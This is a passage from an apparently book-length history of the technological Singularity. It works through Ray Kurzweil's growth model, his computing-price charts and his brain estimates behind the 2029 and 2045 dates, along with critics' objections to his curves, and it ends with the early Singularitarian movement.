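Kurzweil accepts that progress in any particular technology, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve and eventually levels off. As a technology nears its limit, engineers look harder for a replacement, which then starts a new, higher S-curve. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when the parts of a transistor would be only a few atoms wide. He thought three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, would take over.

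Critics often compare exponential growth to rabbits in Australia, which multiplied until they ran short of food and space. Kurzweil replied that an evolutionary process does not use up its main resources, because its tools keep improving and a changing environment keeps supplying new options. He agreed that matter and energy set a final limit on computing but expected computing to reach it only after the twenty-first century. In the 2005 book he estimated that a one-kilogram computer could do about 10^42 calculations a second without overheating, which is 10^16 times his figure for all human brains combined.

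### The model

Kurzweil's small model has two main quantities. V is the power of computing for a fixed price, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power:

V = C1·W

dW/dt = C2·V

Substituting one equation into the other gives dV/dt = C1·C2·V. This is the exponential case from the first section, with p = 1 and a constant doubling time.

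He then adds N, the amount people spend on computing, and assumes that it grows exponentially at a rate g. Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to all the computing in use, which is N times V:

dW/dt = C2·N·V

The percentage growth rate of V is C1·C2·N, so it rises as spending rises. If the growth rate starts at r, the solution is

V = V0·exp[(r/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. Suppose computing power initially grows at 10% a year and spending grows at 2%. After 35 years spending has doubled, so computing power is growing at 20% a year and its doubling time has fallen from 6.9 years to about 3.5. When r and g both equal 1, the formula becomes exp(e^t − 1), Sandberg's example of a curve that eventually exceeds every exponential but is finite at every date.

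The solution Kurzweil printed is slightly different. It raises a constant to a multiple of t and then raises the result to another multiple of t, which gives an exponent proportional to t², so the growth rate rises linearly. This looks like an algebra mistake, because the formula he fitted to the data is a double exponential.

Kurzweil's treatment of spending has a larger effect. In his equations, spending grows with time, regardless of progress in computing. In his verbal account, people spend more because computing has become more effective, so N should depend on V. If N were proportional to V, the equation would become dV/dt = k·V², the hyperbolic case with p = 2. Growth would be hyperbolic even if N were proportional to a small positive power of V. His verbal account therefore implies a mathematical singularity that his equations avoid.

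### The charts

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from throughout the twentieth century. For each machine, he divided its speed in calculations per second by its price in constant dollars to get the speed that $1,000 would buy. He plotted the results against the year on a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the value by the same amount and exponential growth appears as a straight line.

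The machines on Kurzweil's chart belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators such as those used in the 1890 American census, relays, vacuum tubes, discrete transistors, and integrated circuits, the only paradigm that Moore's law describes. The points curve upwards even on the chart's logarithmic scale. He found that speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001.

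He fitted this formula to the data, where Y is the year:

calculations a second for $1,000 = 10^[6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11]

For 1900 the exponent is 6 − 11 = −5, so $1,000 bought one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000 it is 20.4 − 11 = 9.4, or about 2.5 billion calculations a second. The doubling time on this curve falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000. For the years after 2000, Kurzweil assumed that computers would mostly do the simple calculations of neural networks, which he thought were at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones. He estimated that this assumption was equivalent to about six years of progress.

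The growth rate in the formula rises by a factor of 3.4 each century, or 1.2% a year. The model makes the growth rate proportional to spending on computing, so that spending should also have grown by only 1.2% a year. Kurzweil's figures for 2005 to 2030 imply spending growth of about 10% a year. The formula may describe the historical prices well, but the model can explain them only if most of the extra spending produces no extra progress.

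His other main chart covers milestones in evolution and human history, including the first cells, the Cambrian explosion (when most of the main groups of animals appeared), the first humans, agriculture, writing, printing and the computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one, both on logarithmic scales. With rounded dates, agriculture began 10,000 years ago and writing followed 5,000 years later, so agriculture is plotted at 10,000 across and 5,000 up.

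The points fall near a straight line that runs from billions of years down to a few years. Milestones 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years ago, for example, would lie exactly on a line, because the wait after each one is half the time from that milestone to the present. In a further version, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists of milestones from sources including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. Critics have attacked both the choice of milestones and the axes.

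Kurzweil estimated separately that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. From this he derived his best-known comparison, that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. His total can be reproduced by counting each decade at the rate it reaches at the end:

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

If the rate rises smoothly through each decade, the total is about 14,800. Kurzweil defined no unit of progress for measuring the rate, so this figure is much less reliable than the prices of computers.

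### The price of a brain

To turn the computing curve into dates, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing power. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. For the human race he multiplied this by 10 billion people, which gives 2 × 10^26.

The date when $1,000 buys one brain's worth of computing follows from the fitted formula. Since 2 × 10^16 is 10^16.3, the exponent has to equal 16.3:

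6 × 3.4^x − 11 = 16.3

This gives 3.4^x = 4.55, so x = 1.238 centuries after 1900, or late 2023. The same method gives the other dates in his essay.

| Computing power | For $1,000 | For one cent |
|---|---|---|
| One human brain | 2023 | 2037 |
| All human brains | 2049 | 2059 |

The acceleration in the curve matters more for the later dates. If the doubling time had stayed at its 2000 value of 1.2 years, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain in about 2028, only four years later than with the acceleration. It would buy the computing power of all human brains in about 2068, nineteen years later than with the acceleration.

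For the 2005 book, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power differently, by scaling up from parts of the brain that researchers had already imitated in software. Moravec's work on the retina gave 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain. Lloyd Watts's model of hearing needed 10^11 for a task that uses at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10^14. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps to control movement, needed 10^8, which scales up to 10^15. Kurzweil adopted 10^16 to be safe. He thought that copying a particular person's mind, with its memories and personality, might take 10^19.

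Kurzweil's chart showed that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second by about 2025. He moved the date up to 2020 by assuming that people would use specialized chips and the idle time of computers on the internet. As in Moravec's forecasts, errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power have little effect on the date if the trend holds. Kurzweil calculated that an estimate a thousand times too low would delay the Singularity by about eight years, and an estimate a billion times too low would delay it by about twenty-one.

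### From hardware to 2029

Kurzweil expects a machine to pass the Turing test, the common name for Turing's imitation game, in 2029, and he has bet on it. Like Moravec, he accepts that hardware alone is not enough, and he called the software of intelligence even more important.

Kurzweil expected most of that software to come from reverse engineering the brain, which means finding out how each region processes information and writing programs that do the same. He thought a program could reproduce what a region does without imitating each neuron. The resolution of brain scanners and the amount of data they produced were both doubling about every year, and by 2005 researchers had working models of a couple of dozen regions. Kurzweil predicted effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s and machines that match human intelligence by the end of that decade.

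Kurzweil has no formula for this part of the argument like the one for computer prices, and the ten years or so he allows between cheap hardware and finished software is his judgement. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his argument by a research group that studies forecasts of AI, points out that he argues software will develop quickly but never measures in years how its progress compares with that of hardware. Better scanners show that the supply of data is growing exponentially, but this does not mean that understanding grows at the same rate, because each new region of the brain might be harder to explain than the last. Kurzweil estimated that the productivity of programmers doubled only every six years.

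### From all human brains to 2045

The date of the Singularity comes from a comparison between all the computing power that people buy in a year and all the human brains on Earth. With the figures that AI Impacts collected from the book, the calculation runs as follows:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations a second.
2. The world will spend about $10^12, or a trillion dollars, on computing each year. That is 10^9 purchases of $1,000.
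3. The new computing power each year will therefore be 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 calculations a second.
4. Ten billion brains at 10^16 each also make 10^26, so machines bought in one year will equal all of humanity.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations a second.
6. The new computing power each year will then be 10^9 × 10^26 = 10^35, a billion times the figure for all human brains.

Kurzweil set the date of the Singularity at 2045, when he expected a billionfold expansion of intelligence. He considered the early 2030s but rejected that date because he expected machines only to equal humanity's intelligence by then, which he did not regard as a profound expansion.

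Going from 10^17 to 10^26 calculations a second for $1,000 between 2032 and 2045 would take about thirty doublings, or one every five months, which is much faster than Kurzweil's charts show. He also gave a higher figure for the early 2030s, about 10^20, which counts specialized chips and idle computers. Starting from that figure would take about twenty doublings, or one every eight months. This is close to the pace of the 2001 formula, so the date 2045 depends on the higher figure.

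The curve continues through 2045 without a break. The next table shows when the computing power added each year would reach various multiples of the combined computing power of all human brains, as calculated from the 2001 formula assuming constant spending of a trillion dollars a year.

| Multiple of all human brains | Calculations a second for $1,000 | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^17 | 2026 |
| 1,000 | 10^20 | 2034 |
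| 1 million | 10^23 | 2042 |
| 1 billion | 10^26 | 2049 |
| 1 trillion | 10^29 | 2055 |

The formula puts the billionfold mark slightly later than the 2005 book does. Growth is finite at every date in the table, and the doubling time shortens only gradually, from about eleven months in 2026 to about seven in 2055. A forecaster who thought a thousandfold expansion profound enough could use the same curve to date the Singularity to 2034. Von Foerster did not have to choose a threshold, because his formula was undefined at his doomsday date.

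AI Impacts found no clear reason for Kurzweil's choice of a billionfold expansion, and suggested that the date of such an expansion makes more sense as the latest by which something disruptive should have happened. It also noted that he compares the brains alive at one time with only the computers made in a single year. Computers last several years, so the total in use would be somewhat larger, but at these growth rates counting them all moves the date very little.

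A more serious assumption is that computing power can be used as a measure of intelligence. Kurzweil counts every machine as if it ran software at least as good as a brain's.

### People merging with machines

Kurzweil expects people to become part of the superhuman intelligence. In the 2005 book he described nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, which would enter the brain through its capillaries and communicate with neurons. Billions of them could create a virtual reality by replacing the signals from a person's eyes, ears and skin. They could also add to the brain's hundred trillion connections between neurons, and might eventually multiply them by a million.

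Kurzweil expected the machine part of such a mind to predominate in the 2030s, because he reckoned that machine intelligence doubles in capability every year while the biological part does not improve. At that rate, an implant that began with 1% of a brain's capacity would overtake the brain in the seventh year. He also predicted that nanobots would repair the body and reverse ageing, and that nanotechnology would make most goods from cheap raw materials.

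Good imagined a separate machine, and Vinge expected the human era to end even if superhuman intelligence came from links between people and computers. Kurzweil thought civilization would still be human, since people would have made the machines and merged with them. He acknowledged that some people would refuse to be enhanced. To them, he thought, the new intelligences would seem like "transcendent servants" who used a trivial part of their powers to meet human needs.

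Kurzweil also disagreed with Vinge's stronger statements about the limits of prediction. Like Vinge, he compared the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, but he added that physicists have learned much about black holes without entering one. He argued that people whose intelligence grew during the change would keep understanding more of it.

Kurzweil also differs from Good on timing. Good expected an explosion almost at once, while Kurzweil expected human-level machines in 2029 and the Singularity sixteen years later. He predicted that machines would redesign themselves in ever faster cycles. In the 2001 essay he imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times as intelligent and as fast as a person today, who would use their first discoveries to become faster still. But his calculation of 2045 leaves out this feedback and simply extends the trend in computer prices. If machines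 sped up their own design in the 2030s, computing should improve faster than the trend and reach his billionfold mark before 2045.

### The restatements of 2024 and 2026

In the 2024 book Kurzweil wrote that the world had "kept on schedule for the Singularity". He stressed that the word is a metaphor and that he does not expect any rate of change to become infinite. In his new description of the merger, nanotechnology would connect the brain to layers of "virtual neurons in the cloud", so much of the added intelligence would run on computers outside the body.

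Kurzweil's chart of computing prices had also changed. It covers 1939 to 2023, and the trend is a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means ordinary exponential growth without the upward curve he had found in 2001. He reported that a dollar in 2023 bought 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation. That is about 13.5 doublings in eighteen years, or one about every 16 months. In 2005 he had put the doubling time at about a year, and his calculation of 2045 required it to get shorter still.

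At one doubling every 16 months, the generous figure for 2032 would need twenty doublings, or about 27 years, to reach the billionfold mark in 2059. The lower figure would need thirty doublings, or 40 years, and reach it in 2072. In the introduction to the new book, Kurzweil cites his 2005 book for the 2045 date.

Kurzweil may now have a smaller expansion in mind. The publisher's summary describes the Singularity of 2045 as a millionfold increase in people's intelligence. If everyone received it, the total would be a million times all human intelligence today, a thousandth of the 2005 criterion. Reaching that total would take ten fewer doublings. Starting from the generous figure, the date would again be about 2045, but only because the criterion is lower.

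The merger also raises the question of whether the enhanced person is still the same person. In one of the essays reissued in 2020, Kurzweil argued that an exact copy of him would not be him, because the original could still be alive. Gradually replacing his brain would have the same result as copying him and destroying the original, so it should also end his life. But the body already replaces its own material all the time, and he left this puzzle unsolved.

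By the time of the new book, Kurzweil expected early versions of such copies soon. According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report on his forecasts, he thinks the messages, photographs and videos people leave online will make it possible to simulate particular people in the late 2020s. He calls such a simulation "You 2". He expects brain–computer interfaces to follow in the 2030s, and nanobots to make the connection closer after that.

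In November 2026, Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* published new remarks by Kurzweil and identified him as an adviser to Subsense, a brain–computer interface company. He said that people had put language and purpose into a machine, and that this was "a way of us expanding who we are". He expected the expansion to continue exponentially but gave no date in the published remarks. The article also quoted the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warned that people who enhance themselves too far might unknowingly end their own lives.

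## Objections to the growth curves, 2000–2021

Kurzweil's dates depend on past trends continuing, so his critics concentrated on the trends. Some argued that his data and axes would have shown acceleration no matter what had happened. Others accepted that growth had been fast but gave reasons to expect a slowdown, including the physical limits of computers and the difficulty of understanding the brain. Several of them thought machines would eventually overtake people and disputed only the date.

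### The choice of data

The biologist PZ Myers objected to the milestones on Kurzweil's chart of evolution and history, which include the first mammals, primates and humans. *Is the Singularity Near?* (2011) quotes his argument that the cow lineage can be divided in a similar way. A cow's ancestors became mammals, then hoofed mammals, then ruminants, then cattle, and the later steps are much closer together than the first. Myers asked whether cows had also been on course to the Singularity. People who trace the ancestry of any living species tend to make finer distinctions among its more recent ancestors.

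Kurzweil answered with the chart that combines fifteen lists of milestones by other people. It shows that he did not invent the pattern, but the compilers could all have had the same bias. They lived in roughly the same period and had much better records of recent events than of distant ones. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who found a similar pattern in his own list of notable events, warned that differences in how people remember the recent and distant past might account for all of the apparent acceleration.

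The lists came to Kurzweil through Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who had collected fourteen sets of milestones for two earlier articles. Modis became one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics. He complained that Kurzweil used the correlation coefficient to show how well his lines fitted. The coefficient measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation, and it can be perfect even when the fit is terrible. If a model predicts 10, 20 and 30 and the observations are 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 100%, although every prediction is ten times too high.

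Kurzweil may also have been selective about which technologies he charted. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* calls his charts a wake-up call for people unused to thinking about exponential change, but accuses him of leaving out the many technologies that did not follow his law. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made a similar complaint in *The Singularity Is Far*. He shared Kurzweil's ethical outlook but thought that Kurzweil saw Moore's law everywhere.

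Kurzweil's 2005 book charted the clock speed of microprocessors, the number of steps a chip takes each second, but that trend failed almost at once. The fastest desktop chips ran at about 3.8 gigahertz in 2004 and about 6 twenty years later. Doubling every three years would have brought them close to 400. Chips became too hot to run faster, so engineers put more processors on each one. The series shows that a trend can stop within months of being published, although computing continued to get cheaper, which supports Kurzweil's view that engineers overcome each obstacle.

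### A chart that always ends today

Kurzweil's milestone chart has logarithmic scales on both axes, and its last point lies about thirty years before he published it. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Kevin Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that, on that trend, inventions as important as the computer should already be arriving about a week apart. Drum, a political blogger, agreed with Kurzweil that human-level machines were about twenty years away.

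In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, argued that the line would have pointed to the present no matter what year it was drawn. He gave the hypothetical example of Benjamin Franklin, who died in 1790, drawing the same chart in 1800.

An invented series shows how far Kelly was right. Suppose milestones fell in the years below, and also in 1750 and 1875. The points lie exactly on a sloping line if the wait for the next milestone is always the same percentage of the time from the current one to the year the chart is drawn.

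| Milestone | Wait for the next | Share of the time to 2000 | Share of the time to 1800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6000 BC | 4,000 years | 50% | 51% |
| 2000 BC | 2,000 years | 50% | 53% |
| AD 1 | 1,000 years | 50% | 56% |
| 1000 | 500 years | 50% | 63% |
| 1500 | 250 years | 50% | 83% |

Plotted from 2000, the points form a perfect line. If they are plotted from 1800 instead, the older points hardly move, and on an axis that covers billions of years nobody would notice whether a wait was 50% or 56% of the time left. Only the last point or two would look wrong. But a person in 1800 would have chosen different recent events. With milestones in 1650 and 1725 instead of 1750, the waits after 1500 and 1650 would be 150 and 75 years, again half of the time left, and the line would point to 1800.

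Kelly exaggerated when he wrote that any graph of this type shows a singularity now. Milestones exactly a thousand years apart would give a flat line, so the axes do not create acceleration by themselves. They do make errors in the old points hard to see, and they make the end date depend on the recent points, where the choice of events is most open to bias.

Kurzweil gave Drum and Kelly the same answer, in an email that Drum published and again in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006). He said that a line on this kind of chart cannot be extended into the future, because a logarithmic scale of time before the present has no place for future dates. The chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past, he said, and a forecast needs an ordinary time axis, like the one on his chart of computing prices. He was right about that, but in giving this answer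 he conceded that the milestones give no date for the Singularity, even though he had titled the chart "Countdown to Singularity".

### No knee in the curve

Kurzweil also wrote that exponential growth seems slow until it reaches the "knee of the curve", where it becomes explosive. Modis and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who discussed the Singularity in a talk at Stanford in 2006, both objected that an exponential has no knee. The reason is a property of the formula:

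I0·e^(k(t + s)) = e^(ks) × I0·e^(kt)

Moving s years along the curve multiplies its height by a fixed factor, e^(ks). If the chart's vertical scale grows by the same factor, the curve looks identical.

A quantity that doubles every year grows from 1 to 1,024 in ten years, and a chart of those years seems to bend upwards in about year 7. A chart of twenty years goes up to about a million and seems to bend in about year 17, while the first bend disappears into the flat part at the bottom. Kelly added to his essay a set of such charts by Philip Winston, each ten years longer than the one before, and concluded that the Singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer.

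Kurzweil agreed that an exponential "looks the same everywhere", but argued that its effects differ along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three years, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, also in three years, and this changed the lives of ordinary people.

This is a good reply, because a smooth increase can have sudden consequences, as when steadily warming water boils. But a forecaster cannot find the boiling point of water from a chart of rising temperature, or the level of computing power that would transform the world from a chart of its growth. Finding that level requires other evidence, and Kurzweil chose his billionfold expansion by judgement.

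### Exponential or S-curve?

Modis's main objection was that a logistic curve, which levels off, fit the same data at least as well as an exponential. He measured change by assuming that his milestones were equally important, so a short gap between two of them meant rapid change. In a 2002 article, he fitted both curves to the results. The midpoint of his logistic curve was close to the time of writing, which meant the rate of change was near its maximum and would soon decline.

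Early data cannot settle this kind of dispute. The table compares an exponential curve with two logistic curves that have different ceilings. All three start at 1 with the same growth rate, to within 1%.

| Doubling periods | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 100 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 | 31 |
| 7 | 128 | 56 | 114 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 506 |

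After three doubling periods, the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 is 6% below the exponential, which is less than the likely error in a historical estimate of technical progress. After seven, it is less than half the exponential's value. The curve with a ceiling of 1,000 is only 11% below the exponential at that point, so someone who had ruled out a ceiling of 100 would still know little about whether there was a ceiling of 1,000.

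If x is the value of the exponential and K is the ceiling, the ratio of the logistic to the exponential is

1 / (1 + (x − 1)/K)

The gap therefore reaches about 10% only when growth has reached about a tenth of the ceiling. A forecaster whose data are accurate to 10% can't detect the gap before then, and the exponential would pass the ceiling about three doublings later.

A logistic curve fitted to data that have barely begun to level off can have almost any ceiling, so Modis's midpoint was about as uncertain as Kurzweil's dates. In 1963 Price had used a logistic curve to estimate the midpoint in the growth of science, and he seems to have put it too early.

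Kurzweil answered that new technologies start new S-curves. In 2011 he gave the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers shrank until they could make them no smaller, and which transistors then replaced.

A series of S-curves adds up to exponential growth only if each new technology arrives on time and raises the ceiling by about the same factor as the last one did. Ceilings of 100, 10,000 and a million would let growth continue at the old rate, while ceilings of 100, 1,000 and 3,000 would produce a larger S-curve. Kurzweil could point to five successive technologies in computing, which is a reason to expect a sixth, but pressure to find a replacement does not guarantee that one exists.

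Modis returned to the question in a 2021 article, using a test that didn't require fitting a curve to old data. If the exponential trend had held, the previous twenty years would have brought five milestones as important as the internet, nuclear energy, the transistor or the discovery of the structure of DNA, but he found none.

The test is fair in principle, but Modis, like Kurzweil, had to decide what counted as a milestone. CRISPR gene editing, the smartphone and deep learning all appeared or came into wide use in those twenty years. People also need time to recognize a milestone. The transistor dates from 1947, and few people outside electronics would have ranked it with nuclear energy in 1950. Still, the forecast was for five major breaks. Even allowing for some disagreement over individual cases, it would be hard to name five since 2001 that match the items on his list.

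### Inventions per head and output per worker

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at an American naval research centre, claimed in 2005 that innovation had been slowing for more than a century. He took over 7,000 important innovations from a reference book on the history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by the world's population. The rate peaked in 1873. By 2005 it had fallen to about seven innovations a year per billion people, roughly the same as in 1600. He also found that American patents per person peaked in 1915.

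Kurzweil called Huebner's list of innovations arbitrary, the same objection Myers had made to Kurzweil's milestones. Huebner also divided the number of innovations by world population, which hides the growth in total output. Seven innovations per billion people came to about 4 a year in 1600, when the world had some 550 million people, and to about 45 a year in 2005, more than ten times as many. Total output is the relevant measure for a claim that technology is accelerating. The rate per person is a better measure of how much effort each innovation takes, and its fall agrees with other evidence of diminishing returns to research.

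In 2019 American residents received about 500 patents per million people, more than the 1915 peak of a little over 400. This is weak evidence that inventiveness recovered, because changes in patent law and company strategy also affect the number of patents.

The economist Robert Gordon of Northwestern University used a better measure. Total factor productivity is the part of economic output that growth in labour and capital does not explain, and economists use it as a rough measure of technical progress. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Gordon gave these growth rates for the United States:

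| Period | Growth in total factor productivity, per year |
|---|---|
| 1920–1970 | 1.89% |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57% |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03% |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40% |

Productivity doubles in 37 years at the first rate and in about 173 years at the last. Computing power per dollar increased enormously between 1970 and 2014, yet productivity grew much more slowly than in the fifty years before. Gordon argued that electricity, running water, the car and modern medicine changed almost every part of life, and that a country can make each of those changes only once. Computers mainly changed entertainment, communication and office work, which are a small part of the economy.

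Kurzweil's defence is that official statistics miss most of the improvement, because a computer that costs the same as last year's can do far more. Gordon replied to such arguments that the statistics had always missed a great deal, and had also undercounted the benefits of electric light and antibiotics, so the error can explain the slowdown only if it has become much larger. His figures show that even very rapid progress in computing had not, by 2014, produced rapid progress in general, though they do not refute Kurzweil's charts of computing prices.

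### Three sceptics in 2008

In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* devoted an issue to the Singularity. As *Slipping towards the Singularity* (2008) notes, Vinge wrote about how to recognize its approach and Robin Hanson about its economics. The magazine also asked prominent scientists and engineers for their opinions, and several were doubtful.

The psychologist Steven Pinker saw "not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity". He argued that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely, and gave the examples of domed cities, jet-packs and nuclear-powered cars, which people imagined when he was a child. He added that processing power does not solve problems by itself. His examples are a reasonable warning about forecasts in general, but people also imagined moon landings and pocket telephones, and he gives no way to tell the predictions that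 came true from those that failed.

Gordon Moore, whose law the forecasters relied on, thought that the Singularity would never happen, though he admitted that he did not know why he felt that way. His main reason was that human evolution had produced much more than intellect. People can manipulate objects with their fingers, and he did not see how machines would close the whole gap even if they became intellectually superior. This is an argument against machines replacing people in everything, but it has less force against Good's argument, which requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines.

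Jeff Hawkins, who had founded the handheld-computer company Palm and then turned to brain research, expected intelligent machines but no explosion. He argued that intelligence depends largely on experience, so each new machine would need time to train in its field. He also argued that there are limits to how large and fast a computer can be, and that a machine that improved itself would reach them a little sooner than human engineers would, and then stop. His second argument leaves open how far above the human level those limits are.

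The same issue of IEEE Spectrum included *The Consciousness Conundrum*, by the science journalist John Horgan. He noted that the Singularity's enthusiasts tended to be computer specialists. Horgan wrote that he would love to believe in it too, but he thought the brain was too poorly understood for anyone to rebuild a mind in a computer soon.

### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves developed the argument about the brain in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an article for *Technology Review* in October 2011. They wrote that the law of accelerating returns describes past rates of progress, and that such laws "will work until they don't". They accepted that the Singularity might happen one day, but did not expect it by 2045, because it would require much more capable software as well as faster hardware. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints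 long extracts from the article and from Kurzweil's reply.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three ways programmers could get the software: understanding the brain scientifically, copying brains without fully understanding them, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves considered all three unlikely by 2045. They argued that copying would still require knowledge of how the parts behave, and that AI research showed no sign of exponential improvement.

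They expected slow progress because of what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialized knowledge and more complicated theories to make the next advance. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their main example, that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study reveals more variation between neurons. *Existential risk from AI* reproduces a passage in which they added that discoveries in fields such as neuroscience, nuclear fusion and cancer research come irregularly, with long periods of laboratory work alternating with insights whose timing is unpredictable.

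Kurzweil replied on 19 October in *Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011), first complaining that Allen did not seem to have read the 2005 book whose title he had adapted. Kurzweil then answered the charge that his law was not a physical law with an analogy from thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. He argued that overall progress likewise follows a regular path, even though individual projects are unpredictable.

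The comparison between technology and a gas is weaker than it looks. A small flask of gas contains more than a billion billion molecules, which move almost independently, so their irregularities cancel out. Technology depends on far fewer projects, and one invention can affect all of them. Physicists can also derive the behaviour of a gas from the mechanics of its molecules, whereas Kurzweil's law is an observed pattern with a plausible explanation.

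Kurzweil answered the objection about complexity by pointing to the size of the genome. Human DNA has about three billion letters, or about 750 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, so he estimated that it would compress to between 30 and 100 million bytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and describing each one separately would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. The genome is too small to hold that much, so he argued that the brain's design must consist of a modest number of patterns repeated many times. He thought the cortex contained about a billion similar pattern recognizers. Learning adds much more information, but he pointed out that AI systems can learn too.

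Myers had attacked this argument a year earlier. He said that the genome contains molecular tools and rules for using them, not a design of the brain. In his account, the brain takes shape as cells interact during development, in ways that biologists mostly do not understand. Kurzweil protested that he had forecast two decades, not the one that Myers reported. In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (Myers, 2010), Myers replied that the number made no difference, because Kurzweil had given no reason for any date except exponential growth.

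Kurzweil's calculation rules out a brain in which evolution specified every connection separately, but it does not show that the brain is easy to understand. A short set of instructions can produce results that are very hard to work out. The rules of Go, for example, fit on a page, yet people have studied the game for more than two thousand years.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued instead that engineers could scan a brain and simulate it without understanding it. AI Impacts thought that the article by Allen and Greaves offered too little evidence to decide the matter. Even if progress is slow and much remains to be done, one cannot tell whether thirty-four years is enough without measuring both.

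### The objections and later progress in AI

The slowdown in AI that Allen and Greaves predicted from the complexity brake did not happen. Researchers built AI systems from scratch, using few findings from brain research. They trained large language models, which are neural networks, on enormous amounts of text, and the models learned to translate, answer questions and write computer programs. Researchers still cannot explain in detail how the models produce their answers, so Cannon was right that understanding is unnecessary, though he expected the method to be scanning. Kurzweil had admitted in his reply to Allen that much of AI had advanced without insight from the brain. Allen and Greaves may still be right about neuroscience. In 2024 the largest complete wiring diagram of an adult brain was that of a fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons.

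Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) used speech recognition as its example of diminishing returns, describing it as a technology that had almost stopped improving. It suggested, with invented figures, that each 1% gain in accuracy might be ten times as hard as the last. In 2016, researchers at Microsoft reported a system that made about as many mistakes as professional transcribers on a standard set of telephone conversations. But diminishing returns still affect today's neural networks, which typically need several times as much computing for each further reduction in error.

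Developers overcame this largely by spending more. At Kurzweil's latest figure, the computing a dollar buys doubles every 16 months, which makes computing ten times cheaper in about four and a half years. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train the largest models was growing four- or fivefold a year, or tenfold in about eighteen months. Falling prices account for only part of that growth. The rest came from larger budgets, which cannot grow faster than the economy forever.

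Pinker underestimated what processing power could do, since networks gained many new abilities when programmers trained similar designs on more data with more computers. Hawkins was right that machines need training, but this is less of a burden than he thought, because a developer trains a model once and can then run thousands of copies. Nothing has yet tested the physical limits he mentioned. Moore's remark about fingers has held up better, since machines learned to write and program long before robots could handle everyday objects as people do.

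Progress in AI does not affect the criticisms of the charts. Even if the Singularity happened tomorrow, a log-log plot would still point to the year it was drawn, and an exponential curve would still have no knee. In 2006 Hofstadter thought any Singularity was far off. After the release of ChatGPT he came to expect dramatic change soon, but this did not require him to withdraw anything he had said about curves.

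The objections from Huebner, Gordon and Modis concern technology or the economy as a whole, so better AI alone does not answer them. Even if historians come to rank language models with the transistor, they would count as only one milestone, and the trend required five by 2021 and more since. American productivity growth would have to rise to nearly five times its 2004–2014 rate to match that of 1920 to 1970.

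## The Singularity as a movement, 1991–2012

While Kurzweil and his critics argued about dates, other readers of Vinge were trying to make the Singularity happen. They found one another on an internet mailing list in the 1990s. By 2009 there was a research institute, an annual conference and a school devoted to the Singularity, and a panel of leading AI researchers had met to discuss it. Some of its most committed advocates, who had once tried to hasten it, had also come to fear it.

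### From believers to activists

The mailing list belonged to the Extropians, who took their name from *Extropy*, a magazine that the philosopher Max More and the law student Tom Bell started in California in 1988. "Extropy" meant the opposite of entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. Extropians hoped that technology would let people live indefinitely and become more intelligent, and many of them wanted governments to interfere little. In 1991 an Extropian named Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus, coined the word "Singularitarian" for someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity.

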